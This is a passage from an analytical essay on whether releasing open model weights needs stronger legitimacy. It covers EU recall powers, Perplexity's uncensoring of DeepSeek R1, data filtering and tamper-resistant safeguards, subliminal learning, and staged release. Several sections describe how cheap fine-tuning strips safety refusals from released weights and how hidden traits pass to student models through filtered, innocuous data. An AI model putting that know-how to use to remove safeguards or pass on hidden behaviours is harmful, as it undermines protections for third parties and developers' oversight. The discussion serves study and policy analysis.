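The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, but had apparently made no request under Article 93 by early December. Its first formal step was to ask companies for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by late November. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European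 Parliament and a number of researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, up to removal from the market.

If the Commission makes a request soon, it may well concern a hosted model, since incidents involving hosted models have drawn most of its attention. Success in that case would be little evidence of whether it could recall published weights. Any request about an older release, such as WizardLM-2 from 2024, would probably come later. Providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with their duties, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

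The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models puts more weight on what happens before release. Özcan and colleagues write that the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards. It encourages developers to add safeguards beforehand, document the model clearly and tell the companies that build on it about the risks.

### How the use of old models fades

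Published weights may last indefinitely, but most people soon switch to better models, and hosting companies have little reason to reserve machines for a model that few customers request. Even if a developer can't withdraw a model it regrets releasing, the model may have hardly any users after two years.

Evidence on how fast this happens is scarce. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. New models can therefore become popular within a year, but this doesn't show that old ones disappear, since the other five were older or less advanced.

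Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A person who downloads a model once and runs it every day for years adds one to the count, while an automated test that downloads it every night adds hundreds, even though nobody uses those copies. To measure properly how use fades, someone would have to know how many answers each copy generates, and people who run a model privately don't report that.

A simple calculation shows what fading could and couldn't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies of an open-weight assistant give 50,000 sycophantic answers a day when its developer publishes a correction, and that use of the old version halves every 180 days. If U is the starting number and h the halving time in days, the number of sycophantic answers per day after t days is:

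$$U\times 2^{-t/h}$$

After 720 days, or about two years, the daily number of sycophantic answers has fallen to 3,125. The total from the correction onwards is Uh/ln 2, or about 13 million, where U is the daily number at the time of the correction and h is the number of days it takes to halve. If the model were hosted, and the developer ended access after 60 days with no decline in use before then, the total would be 3 million.

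The withdrawal steps can reduce the total even though they can't remove every copy. If deleting the files, persuading hosting companies to do the same and publishing a corrected version cut the halving time to 90 days, the total would fall to about 6.5 million.

Real use will probably decline less smoothly. People who chose the model for its price or its skill at coding will leave when something better appears. Those who chose it because it agrees with them, or because it answers questions that newer models refuse, will stay unless a newer model offers the same behaviour, so the disputed value may fade more slowly than the model's overall use. Software that nobody maintains can also keep calling an old model for a long time. The behaviour may also persist in other models if people have fine-tuned the weights or trained smaller models on the original model's answers.

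Use of an old model can also pick up again after it has faded. If a newer model refuses requests that the old one accepted, people who saved the old model's files can go back to using them without asking the developer.

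## How others change the values of released weights

A developer can't recall published weights, but anyone who has a copy can retrain it and publish the result. This lets outsiders reverse a value choice that the developer still defends.

The original files stay the same. The value choice is therefore permanent in the sense that a version with it will remain available, but nobody has to run it. The values people encounter depend on which version they, or the companies whose apps they use, choose to run.

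### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1

R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, avoids many questions that are politically sensitive in China. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, leaving out any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 answered 97% of them with a stock reply favourable to China and refused the rest. Copies that people run on their own machines do the same, so the behaviour comes from the weights, not just from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. Yet R1 summarised and translated texts on the same subjects without any sign of censorship.

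In February 2025 Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search engine, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776. People could download the weights or use the model through Perplexity's API, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. Perplexity had identified about 300 censored topics, compiled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on answers the company considered factual.

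The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the company's own tests. Human reviewers and AI graders checked the model's answers to more than 1,000 sensitive prompts for evasion, and the model did about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. A test for evasion can't establish Perplexity's claim that the model is "unbiased, accurate, and factual", because a model can answer every question directly and still get the facts wrong.

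### What outside tests found

Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 and found no censored answers. For 600 of the prompts, they then compared the accuracy of its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. One of the judges rated both claims false.

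The researchers suggest that Perplexity's retraining may have made the model less accurate. That is plausible, though the judges can make mistakes too. The comparison also makes the original R1 look better than it would have to an ordinary user, who would have received the stock answer.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a different problem in a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. They searched automatically for topics that a model refuses, instead of using a fixed list of questions. At full precision, the model discussed all the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that they had found other versions refusing. But a copy with its weights rounded to eight bits refused ten groups of these topics. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests and the crackdown, while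 the rounded copy said it could not answer.

Lower precision doesn't usually change a model this much. Perhaps the retraining had moved some weights so slightly that rounding partly cancelled the change, but the study doesn't establish the cause. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision model while its API served the rounded one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. (Naseh and colleagues, who published in May and found no censorship through the API, may have run their tests after the fix. They may also have tested the larger model.)

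The correction was weaker in Chinese as well. A developer known as xlr8harder sent several models 50 requests about subjects such as China's internet censorship. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the requests when he wrote them in Chinese, even though Perplexity's training prompts were multilingual. The test was in March, so the rounded weights may have contributed if he used Perplexity's API. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English.

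Perplexity reversed most of a value choice that DeepSeek did not intend to reverse. It also made its own value choices when it listed the 300 topics and decided which answers were factual. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also describes groups that edited R1's weights directly, and argues that there was no neutral model beneath the censorship but that the censorship could be changed. Someone who objects to DeepSeek's account of Taiwan could therefore object to Perplexity's too, and would then have to train another version.

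Few people could retrain a model of this size. Naseh and colleagues consider retraining roughly 700 billion weights to be beyond the means of academic researchers. People who can't retrain the model themselves can only choose among versions that better-funded groups have made.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

People can also strip open weights of their safeguards against dangerous requests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of models with these safeguards removed. Developers and researchers have therefore looked for protections that last through further training.

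In training-data curation, a developer removes text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, before the model's initial training. The model then has little dangerous knowledge to reveal, even if it complies with harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. In that experiment, curation was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce performance.

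*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a study in which filtering training data was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filters also remove harmless documents. A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Some models trained on filtered data have withstood thousands of steps of further training, but that much training may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

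Curation also works for only some kinds of safeguard. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing the data for an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but removing examples of a simple tendency, such as toxicity, does not. This makes sense because restoring knowledge of a field requires teaching the model a great deal, whereas a model can learn to comply or refuse from a few examples.

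Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In one approach, the developer simulates an outsider's retraining during training and adjusts the weights to make such retraining less effective. Papers that propose these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of hostile examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. The UK AI Security Institute says that dozens of examples can undo current methods. The methods that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

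If these techniques improve, they will protect mistaken value choices too. If DeepSeek had made R1's refusals tamper-resistant, Perplexity's 40,000 prompts might have had little effect, or might have worked only by making R1 worse at mathematics. If DeepSeek had instead removed every text about the 1989 protests from the initial training data, Perplexity would have had to teach R1 the history as well as train it to answer. Perplexity might also have overlooked some of the gaps, because a model trained without any texts about an event can't refuse to discuss it in a recognisable way.

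At present, a contested choice is more likely to become permanent if it concerns what a model knows than how it behaves. A developer couldn't make an assistant's flattery permanent even if it wanted to, because nobody has a reliable way to protect a tendency against retraining. But a filter for dangerous knowledge can already reflect a contested judgement. Casper and colleagues point out that attacking and defending computer systems require closely related skills, so a filter meant to stop attackers could also make the model less useful to defenders. A hospital that wanted to protect its network with that model would have to restore the missing knowledge itself.

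### Traits that pass to other models

A model's values can spread without anyone copying its weights. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. If the answers express a value openly, the student may learn it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The student then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and some of the censorship spread to other topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell, so those tests would not have exposed the change.

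DeepSeek itself made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues found that these censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts, but Rager and colleagues found that the largest of the six refused many topics that the Llama model they compared it with would discuss. Naseh's team reused questions that had triggered censorship in R1, while Rager's team searched for topics the smaller model refused, which may explain part of the disagreement.

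In some experiments, a trait has passed to the student even after researchers removed such answers from the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell the teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when they ask for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than before the fine-tuning.

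One explanation is that a preference for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. When a student starts from the same weights and learns to produce those numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction, and it acquires the preference too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of this effect comes from how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in larger OLMo models, where something else must account for much of it.

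### How far subliminal learning reaches

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common low-compute technique called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After training with the standard Qwen prompt, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% under an empty one, close to the 8.9% before training. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all 160 million weights of a Pythia model. The claim that LoRA is responsible therefore seems too strong, although that model is tiny.

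Whether the student must be a copy of the teacher matters even more for how widely a trait can spread. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs with different settings and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
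|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The trait can reach an unrelated model, but usually only weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), after training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern for a skill. A student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student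 built on a different model from the teacher's did not. Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

A trait can also outlast several rounds of copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on lists of numbers the first model had generated. They trained the next copy on that copy's lists, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the copy trained on its lists in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These rates come from three such chains, two of which the researchers picked because the first model produced many usable lists, so they may not be typical.

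When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still leaned in the first teacher's direction. A developer that tested the model only without that prompt would have missed the trait.

Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and they don't establish that a readiness to flatter would spread equally well. Liu and colleagues saw value preferences pass to a smaller model, which is closer to that case. For a developer that wants to reverse a value choice, the risk is greatest among models built on the same weights, and most descendants of an open-weight release are built that way. If the developer corrects its model but reuses training data that the old version wrote, it may bring the old trait back, even after removing every answer that openly expresses it.

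Open weights also allow a more direct form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this transferred preferences more consistently and with less training than learning from finished text did. Customers of a hosted model usually receive only the text, but that can be enough to transfer preferences. Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in the hosted models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Visible values also spread from hosted models, as when the Llama model trained on WildChat picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality on immigration.

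## Does an irreversible release need stronger legitimacy?

Perplexity could retrain R1, but DeepSeek could no longer decide which version anyone else ran. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power for good, which suggests that it owes people a better justification for the values it chose. In steps, the argument is:

1. People who lose a decision can accept it partly because they may be able to change it later.
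2. A developer that has published a model's weights can't change the decision for copies that others hold.
3. A developer therefore needs more justification for the values in an open-weight release than for the same values in a hosted model.

Legitimacy here means the standing that gives people reason to accept a decision they disagree with. A legitimate decision can still be wrong. A voter may think a new tax is foolish and still accept it, because she helped elect the parliament that passed it and the next parliament can repeal it.

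### Why outvoted people accept decisions

In the early 1980s, West German protesters opposed nuclear power stations and new missiles that had majority support. Guggenberger and Offe (1983), in *Politik aus der Basis*, asked how far a majority's vote can bind people who feel as threatened by its result as these protesters did. They start from the idea that a vote in a modern democracy records what most people prefer for now, not which policy is right for all time. On this view, every decision is open to revision, and people can go on disagreeing after the vote. For example, supporters of a defeated tax cut can try again after the next election.

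A decision to build a nuclear power station is harder to reverse. People around Wyhl, a planned site on the Upper Rhine, feared that their children and grandchildren would live in another Ruhr, Germany's old industrial heartland. Guggenberger and Offe argue that a majority endangers the peace a constitution provides if it irreversibly damages the core of what even a minority regards as normal life. Their objection applies only to irreversible decisions that also damage something fundamental.

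Vobruba (2006) states more directly in *The Limits of Legitimation* that outvoted people are more likely to accept a decision the more clearly they can expect it to be reversible, because they may be the majority next time. He says acceptance also depends on how far the two sides differ in what they want and how strongly they want it, and on whether the losers live together in one territory. He is writing about the European Union, where an outvoted government usually represents a majority at home.

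Vobruba offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure it. The hypothesis is also about whether people *will* accept a decision, rather than whether they have reason to, which is the question of legitimacy. The difference seems small here, since a fair chance of reversing a decision is itself a reason to put up with it in the meantime.

He also says that politicians treat a vote against further European integration as provisional but a vote in favour as final. Similarly, a developer can reconsider a decision to withhold weights every few months, but it can't undo publishing them. If each review has a 10% chance of ending in publication, the chance that the weights are public after ten reviews is about 65%.

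Zippelius (1987), in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie*, replies to Guggenberger and Offe. He accepts that minorities find decisions easier to bear if they may criticise them and work to change them. But he holds that people most need a binding procedure when they believe their existence is at stake, because they rarely start a civil war over anything less. If a minority could exempt itself whenever it felt threatened enough, someone would have to judge whether the threat was real, and those who claimed to know better would end up ruling everyone else.

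The fact that a release can't be undone doesn't by itself give every opponent a veto. Somebody has to decide, and a decision to withhold the weights also affects people who disagree with it. Irreversibility can still be a reason to take more care beforehand, as Zippelius distinguishes a majority's right to decide from the good sense to use that right sparingly.

The comparison with voting also overstates developers' legitimacy. DeepSeek never consulted the people who dislike how R1 talks about Taiwan, so they had less say than an outvoted minority. If an elected parliament has a weaker claim to acceptance when it does something permanent, a company that held no vote seems to have a weaker claim still. But a company that publishes a model isn't passing a law, so it may need less legitimacy.

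### What constitutions add

People have long used constitutions to try to put decisions beyond the reach of later majorities. Lawyers call a rule entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary law, for example because an amendment needs two-thirds of parliament or a referendum. Some constitutions contain eternity clauses, which forbid any amendment of certain principles. Hohnerlein explains in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* that entrenchment is in tension with democracy because a minority that later becomes a majority should be able to change the law, but a two-thirds rule lets the new minority block the change.

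One common defence of entrenching constitutional rules against later majorities is that constitutions come from a better process than ordinary laws, with broader agreement or more public participation. The argument about open weights has the same form if "more justification" means a better process. Hohnerlein thinks this defence fails on its own, because ordinary legislation is democratic too. In his view, entrenchment must be justified by what a rule does. It makes sense for standards that help make the majority's laws acceptable to everyone, such as guarantees of the democratic process and of respect for individuals. It is harder to defend for cultural traditions or economic policy.

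For models, this would mean that even an excellent public consultation couldn't justify putting certain values into published weights. A developer could more easily defend a model that treats users of every religion with equal respect than one that takes a side on immigration, no matter how many people it had consulted about each.

The analogy is limited. Hohnerlein separates deliberate attempts to bind later generations from practical obstacles to change that are side effects of a decision. With an open release, the obstacle is usually a side effect, since the developer wants people to use the model and has no way to recall it. Publishing weights also doesn't stop another developer from releasing a model with the opposite values the following week, whereas an eternity clause exists to prevent exactly that kind of change. In this respect a release is more like the power station at Wyhl than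 like a constitution, because it changes the facts that later decisions have to start from.

### The argument from uncertainty

Another argument for caution would apply even if the developer alone bore the consequences of a release. It comes from environmental economics, and *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) traces its most influential version to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to logging. Logging would destroy the forest permanently, and the authorities don't yet know how the costs and benefits of logging compare. Arrow and Fisher concluded that it is worth paying something to wait for that information.

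Fisher later gave three conditions for this. The decision-maker must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, must have some prospect of learning more as time passes, and must be unable to reverse at least one of the options. The options that remain reversible then have an extra value. This is the quasi-option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when more will be learned before it has to be made. (Sunstein calls it simply "option value".)

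An invented example shows how it works. A developer has trained a model and thinks there is an 80% chance that its values are right. It looks two periods ahead, say two years. Hosting reaches fewer people than open release, so both the good and the harm are smaller:

| Value per period | If the values are right | If the values are wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +10 | −30 | 2 |
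| Hosting | +6 | −18 | 1.2 |

If the developer publishes the weights now, they stay public for both periods, and the release is worth:

$$2\times(0.8\times10-0.2\times30)=4$$

Alternatively, it can host the model for the first period and then decide. If it learns nothing in that time, it will publish in the second period anyway, because 2 is more than 1.2. The total is 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, so waiting has cost it 0.8. But suppose that a period of hosting reveals whether the values are wrong. The developer then publishes a good model and withholds a bad one, which is worth 0 from then on:

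$$1.2+0.8\times10+0.2\times0=9.2$$

The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes, 9.2 − 3.2 = 6. It equals the harm of 30 that the developer avoids in the second period, multiplied by the 20% chance of that harm. Waiting therefore beats immediate release by 5.2, although immediate release looked better when the developer expected to learn nothing.

Real hosting won't reveal every error. If it exposes wrong values with probability q and never mistakenly flags right ones, waiting is worth 3.2 + 6q. This exceeds 4 when q is above about 13%, so in this example even quite poor monitoring would justify the delay.

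Some errors, though, are found mainly when outsiders have the weights. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed open models to study sycophancy inside the model. A hosted trial can also give misleading results, as OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did. If a developer learns very little from hosting a model, the second of Fisher's conditions is barely met and most of the quasi-option value disappears. A developer could partly address this by giving selected researchers access to the weights during the waiting period, at some risk of a leak.

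### Why the calculation doesn't say who should decide

The figure of 9.2 is the same whether a chief executive, a regulator or a randomly chosen group of citizens makes the decision, so a dictator with good forecasts could fully satisfy the argument from uncertainty.

The numbers also depend on two judgements that the calculation takes as given. The first is what counts as "wrong". For the assistant that sides with users in their quarrels, people who want comfort might enter +10 in the table where people who want frankness enter −30. The second is whether the evidence after the first period shows an error. A host that decides this alone may have commercial reasons not to find one.

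A total of gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, three people who each gain 10 offset one person who loses 30. Sunstein discusses a second meaning of irreversible loss, the loss of something irreplaceable, such as an endangered species. People still make trade-offs involving such things, but they don't regard a species as interchangeable with a sum of money. If a model with the wrong values helps somebody to kill, better answers for other users won't replace the victim. Analysts can put a number on the death, but the people who will bear the risk may reasonably want a say in that number.

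Waiting also burdens some people more than others. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on the people least able to bear it. A clinic that can't pay for a hosted model, or can't send patients' records to someone else's servers, loses more from a year's delay in an open-weight release than a bank that can use a hosted model.

The argument from uncertainty gives a developer a reason to wait, and the argument from legitimacy gives other people a reason to ask for a say in the decision. A developer could meet one demand without the other, either by consulting widely but releasing the weights before it had learned anything, or by waiting five years and consulting nobody.

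### Nobody has to use an open model

Nobody has to download a model, and someone who dislikes its values can use another one, whereas a law binds even the people who voted against it. An author can't recall a published book any more than a developer can recall released weights, yet hardly anyone thinks a book needs public approval before it appears.

The theorists of majority rule also consider the chance to leave important. Vobruba, drawing on the sociologist Georg Simmel, regards acceptance by people who cannot leave as submission, not recognition. Zippelius treats freedom to emigrate as the ultimate test of whether a state respects its citizens' self-determination. By that standard, users of an open model are in a very good position, because they can stop using it within minutes without giving up their home or job.

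This largely answers the argument for people who choose a model knowing what it is like, but not for the partner in the quarrel, who never opened the assistant. Senator Blackburn can avoid using Gemma, but she can't stop an application built on it from telling other people an invented story about her. Books can do this kind of harm too, so libel law protects people who have never read them. Users of such an application are in between, since they could stop using the model but may not know which one they are talking to.

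### Copies that others can correct

Perplexity was able to retrain DeepSeek's R1 after its release. If outsiders can repair a published model, then releasing it, unlike cutting down a redwood forest, may not be irreversible in the sense that matters for legitimacy.

Suppose that in the example the developer publishes at once, the values turn out to be wrong, and by the second period outsiders have corrected a share c of the copies in use, weighted by use. If corrected copies do no harm, immediate release is worth 4 + 6c. If corrected copies account for half of use, it is worth 7, less than the 9.2 from waiting. Immediate release is better only if they account for more than about 87% of use.

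A share that high is unlikely for the values people argue about most, because the people who run the original model may prefer it as it is. A flattering assistant's bad advice often harms someone other than the user, and that person can't install the corrected version for them. The calculation also counts only the mistakes that outsiders repair, although they can equally remove values that were right.

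Still, the objection shows that irreversibility comes in degrees. If a few hosting companies account for most of the use of a very large model and are willing to replace a faulty version, the developer needs less extra justification for releasing it than for releasing a model that runs on any laptop.

### Lasting effects of hosted models

Someone who quits a job on a hosted assistant's advice doesn't get the job back when the developer corrects the assistant. If lasting effects call for stronger legitimacy, hosted models should need it too.

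Sunstein runs into the same difficulty when writing about the environment. Time runs in only one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense, including the loss of an afternoon spent playing tennis. "Irreversible" is therefore useful only with a narrower meaning. For models, we can separate effects that nobody can undo from a decision that nobody can change. Bad advice has lasting effects wherever the model runs, and the example includes them by counting a loss of 18 in the first period for a hosted model with the wrong values, whatever happens next. But the host can prevent the model from causing more of these effects, which the developer of an open-weight release cannot do.

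A host may find that harder than it sounds. Sunstein describes an American environmental case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly completed project than one that has just started. A proper study of the risks may therefore arrive too late to influence them. Hosted models similarly become harder to withdraw as people come to rely on them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within a week.

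When very many users are attached to a hosted model, it is therefore harder to reverse than its developer's technical control suggests, and its values deserve more scrutiny before release than those of a model in a small trial. But OpenAI did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later. If it had published the weights, it could not have stopped anyone from running them.

### The power that a host keeps

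The most damaging objection is that publishing weights takes away the developer's power to change the decision, whereas outvoted citizens accept a decision because they may later get to change it themselves. The argument therefore works only if people who dislike a model's values can influence its developer, and chatbot users have no vote that could give them a majority on the company's board.

If a company that hosts a model listens only to its investors, users who object to the model's values have no real prospect of changing them. Publishing the weights would improve their chances, because somebody could then retrain the model. Withholding the weights preserves flexibility only for the company, which may use it to make the values worse.

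Flexibility isn't always valuable. Sunstein notes that people sometimes make sacrifices to get rid of it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Someone who expects a government to stop AI companies from writing flyers against its leaders might welcome a published model that writes them, because neither the company nor the government can take it back. Hohnerlein's test may even support such a release, since a fair democratic process requires that people have the means to criticise those in power.

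Waiting can also do permanent damage. Sunstein gives the example of an injunction that blocks a logging road, which keeps workers from removing diseased trees and lets the infection spread through the forest. On climate change, some writers cite irreversibility as a reason to cut emissions now, while others cite it as a reason to delay, because nobody can recover money spent on cuts. A year of exclusive hosting would do the same kind of damage if it gave one company a lasting hold over a market or public debate. In the numerical example, immediate release would be better if this damage were greater than 5.2.

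The objection is weaker where the harm falls on people who don't use the model. They can't protect themselves by retraining a copy, because other people control the copies that hurt them. If a company hosts the model, those people can complain to the host, and a court or regulator can order it to act. When the host complies, the correction can reach all the users it serves directly. Blackburn's complaint got Gemma removed from Google's own website, but not from the applications built on the model.

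The argument should therefore claim only that publishing a model's weights needs extra justification to the extent that it removes a way for people harmed by the model's errors to get them corrected. These people lose a lot if the company hosting the model answers complaints, explains its decisions and obeys the courts. A company that ignores everybody takes little from them by publishing, and it can't fairly cite reversibility as a reason to withhold the weights, since it has no intention of reversing anything at their request.

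### When a similar model is already public

A developer may reply that people can already download something much like its model, so withholding its own would prevent very little harm. The example partly supports this. If nine-tenths of the good and the harm would happen anyway, every figure in the example shrinks to a tenth, and the advantage of waiting falls from 5.2 to 0.52. Waiting is still better, but a fixed loss of 1 from the delay would reverse the result.

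However, the models have to be similar in the value under dispute. An open model that is equally good at coding doesn't affect a dispute about flattery unless it also flatters. Even a real equivalent may be little known, hard to run or already losing users. Since people gradually stop using older models, a new release can revive a value choice that was disappearing from use.

Once one developer has published a model, nine others can each correctly say that their own release adds little, even though the ten releases together make the value choice very hard to escape. The first developer can't use this excuse, so the argument for stronger legitimacy is strongest for models that do something no public model yet does.

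### Which values the argument covers

After these objections, the demand for extra justification varies a great deal from one value choice to another:

| Value choice | Who bears most of the harm if it is wrong | Can they avoid the model? |
|---|---|---|
| How warm or brief the answers are | The user | Usually |
| How readily it sides with the user in a quarrel | The user and the other person | The user can; the other person can't |
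| Which side it favours in political disputes | Users, and everyone affected if it shifts public opinion | Users can; others can't |
| How readily it answers questions about accusations against a named person | The person named | No |
| Which dangerous requests it helps with | The victims | No |

The argument has little bearing on warmth or brevity. A gushing assistant may annoy its users, but they can tell it to be brief, retrain it or use another one. The people put at risk when a model complies with dangerous requests or invents accusations have none of these options, and publishing the model's weights removes most of the chance that its developer can correct it centrally.

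The argument also applies to errors that affect some users, not just non-users. A child using a homework app hasn't chosen the model behind it. The freedom to leave isn't a good answer for that child, or for a user in the middle of a delusion, because neither has a real choice.

Harm to non-users isn't sufficient either. Nearly everything people do affects others slightly, and a developer couldn't seek wider approval for every model habit that might irritate a non-user. Guggenberger and Offe are concerned only with damage to the foundations of a minority's life. Vobruba adds that losers are less likely to accept a decision if it affects their existence but barely matters to the majority. An invented criminal accusation fits that description, since it may ruin one person while the model's millions of users never notice it.

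An open model that refuses too much mostly harms its users, who can switch to another model or remove the refusals, while one that refuses too little mostly harms people who can do neither. That is a reason for a developer to lean towards strictness in weights it can't recall, but it isn't a general rule, because strictness can also harm people who don't use the model. For example, filtering out knowledge of network attacks can leave a hospital less well protected, which puts its patients at risk.

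## Procedures for choosing values before an irreversible release

If a developer owes people extra justification for values it can't withdraw, it has to provide that justification before it publishes the weights. It could release the model in stages, consult the public, require more than a simple majority for the decision, or make sure somebody can still revise it. All of these take time and money, and most value choices don't warrant them.

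### Which decisions warrant a special procedure

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for making a decision democratically is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, the people affected can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. The choice of how readily an assistant answers questions about accusations against a named person meets all three conditions, unlike the choice of how long its answers should be.

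The paper's Democracy Levels describe how much power a company or government has handed over. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate them with rules on persuasion by AI, but they apply equally well to publishing weights:

| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example for an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs | A citizens' panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
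| L2 | Specifies | The panel writes the release conditions, which apply unless the company vetoes them under criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The company can't veto a feasible decision |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A panel with binding powers meets before every open release |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such panels |

By this measure, Meta's Oversight Board operates at L4 when it rules on single posts but only at L1 when it advises on policy. Its binding power therefore covers the decisions that are easiest to reverse. A company that copied this arrangement for a model would let outsiders overrule single answers but keep control of the values behind them. Ovadya and colleagues note, however, that the board was not designed to be representative.

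The paper also lists questions to help an organisation choose a level, on topics such as public trust, uncertainty and the need for speed. None of them is about whether the decision can be reversed. A hosted model and an open-weight model with the same refusal rules could therefore end up at the same level unless the developer adds that question.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer hosts the model, then gives selected people the weights, and only then publishes them. This helps with the problem of committing to values before learning how they work in practice. Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that some weights might only ever go to verified users with approved purposes. They don't spell out the conditions, but a developer could set some like these:

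| Stage | What the developer can learn | Example of a condition for the next stage | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | How the model treats ordinary users | No invented accusation in 300,000 checked answers about named people | The version everyone uses |
| Limited access to the weights | What outsiders can make the model do by retraining it | Testers can't make it more dangerous than an agreed limit | Further access, but not leaked copies |
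| Open weights | How people use and change it without supervision | None | Only its own distribution |

The figure is 300,000 because a model that invented an accusation once in every 100,000 such answers would have about a 5% chance of inventing none in that many. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower. This assumes that the checkers catch every invention and that people will ask similar questions after the release. Hosting is not a very good test of the second assumption, which is one reason for the middle stage.

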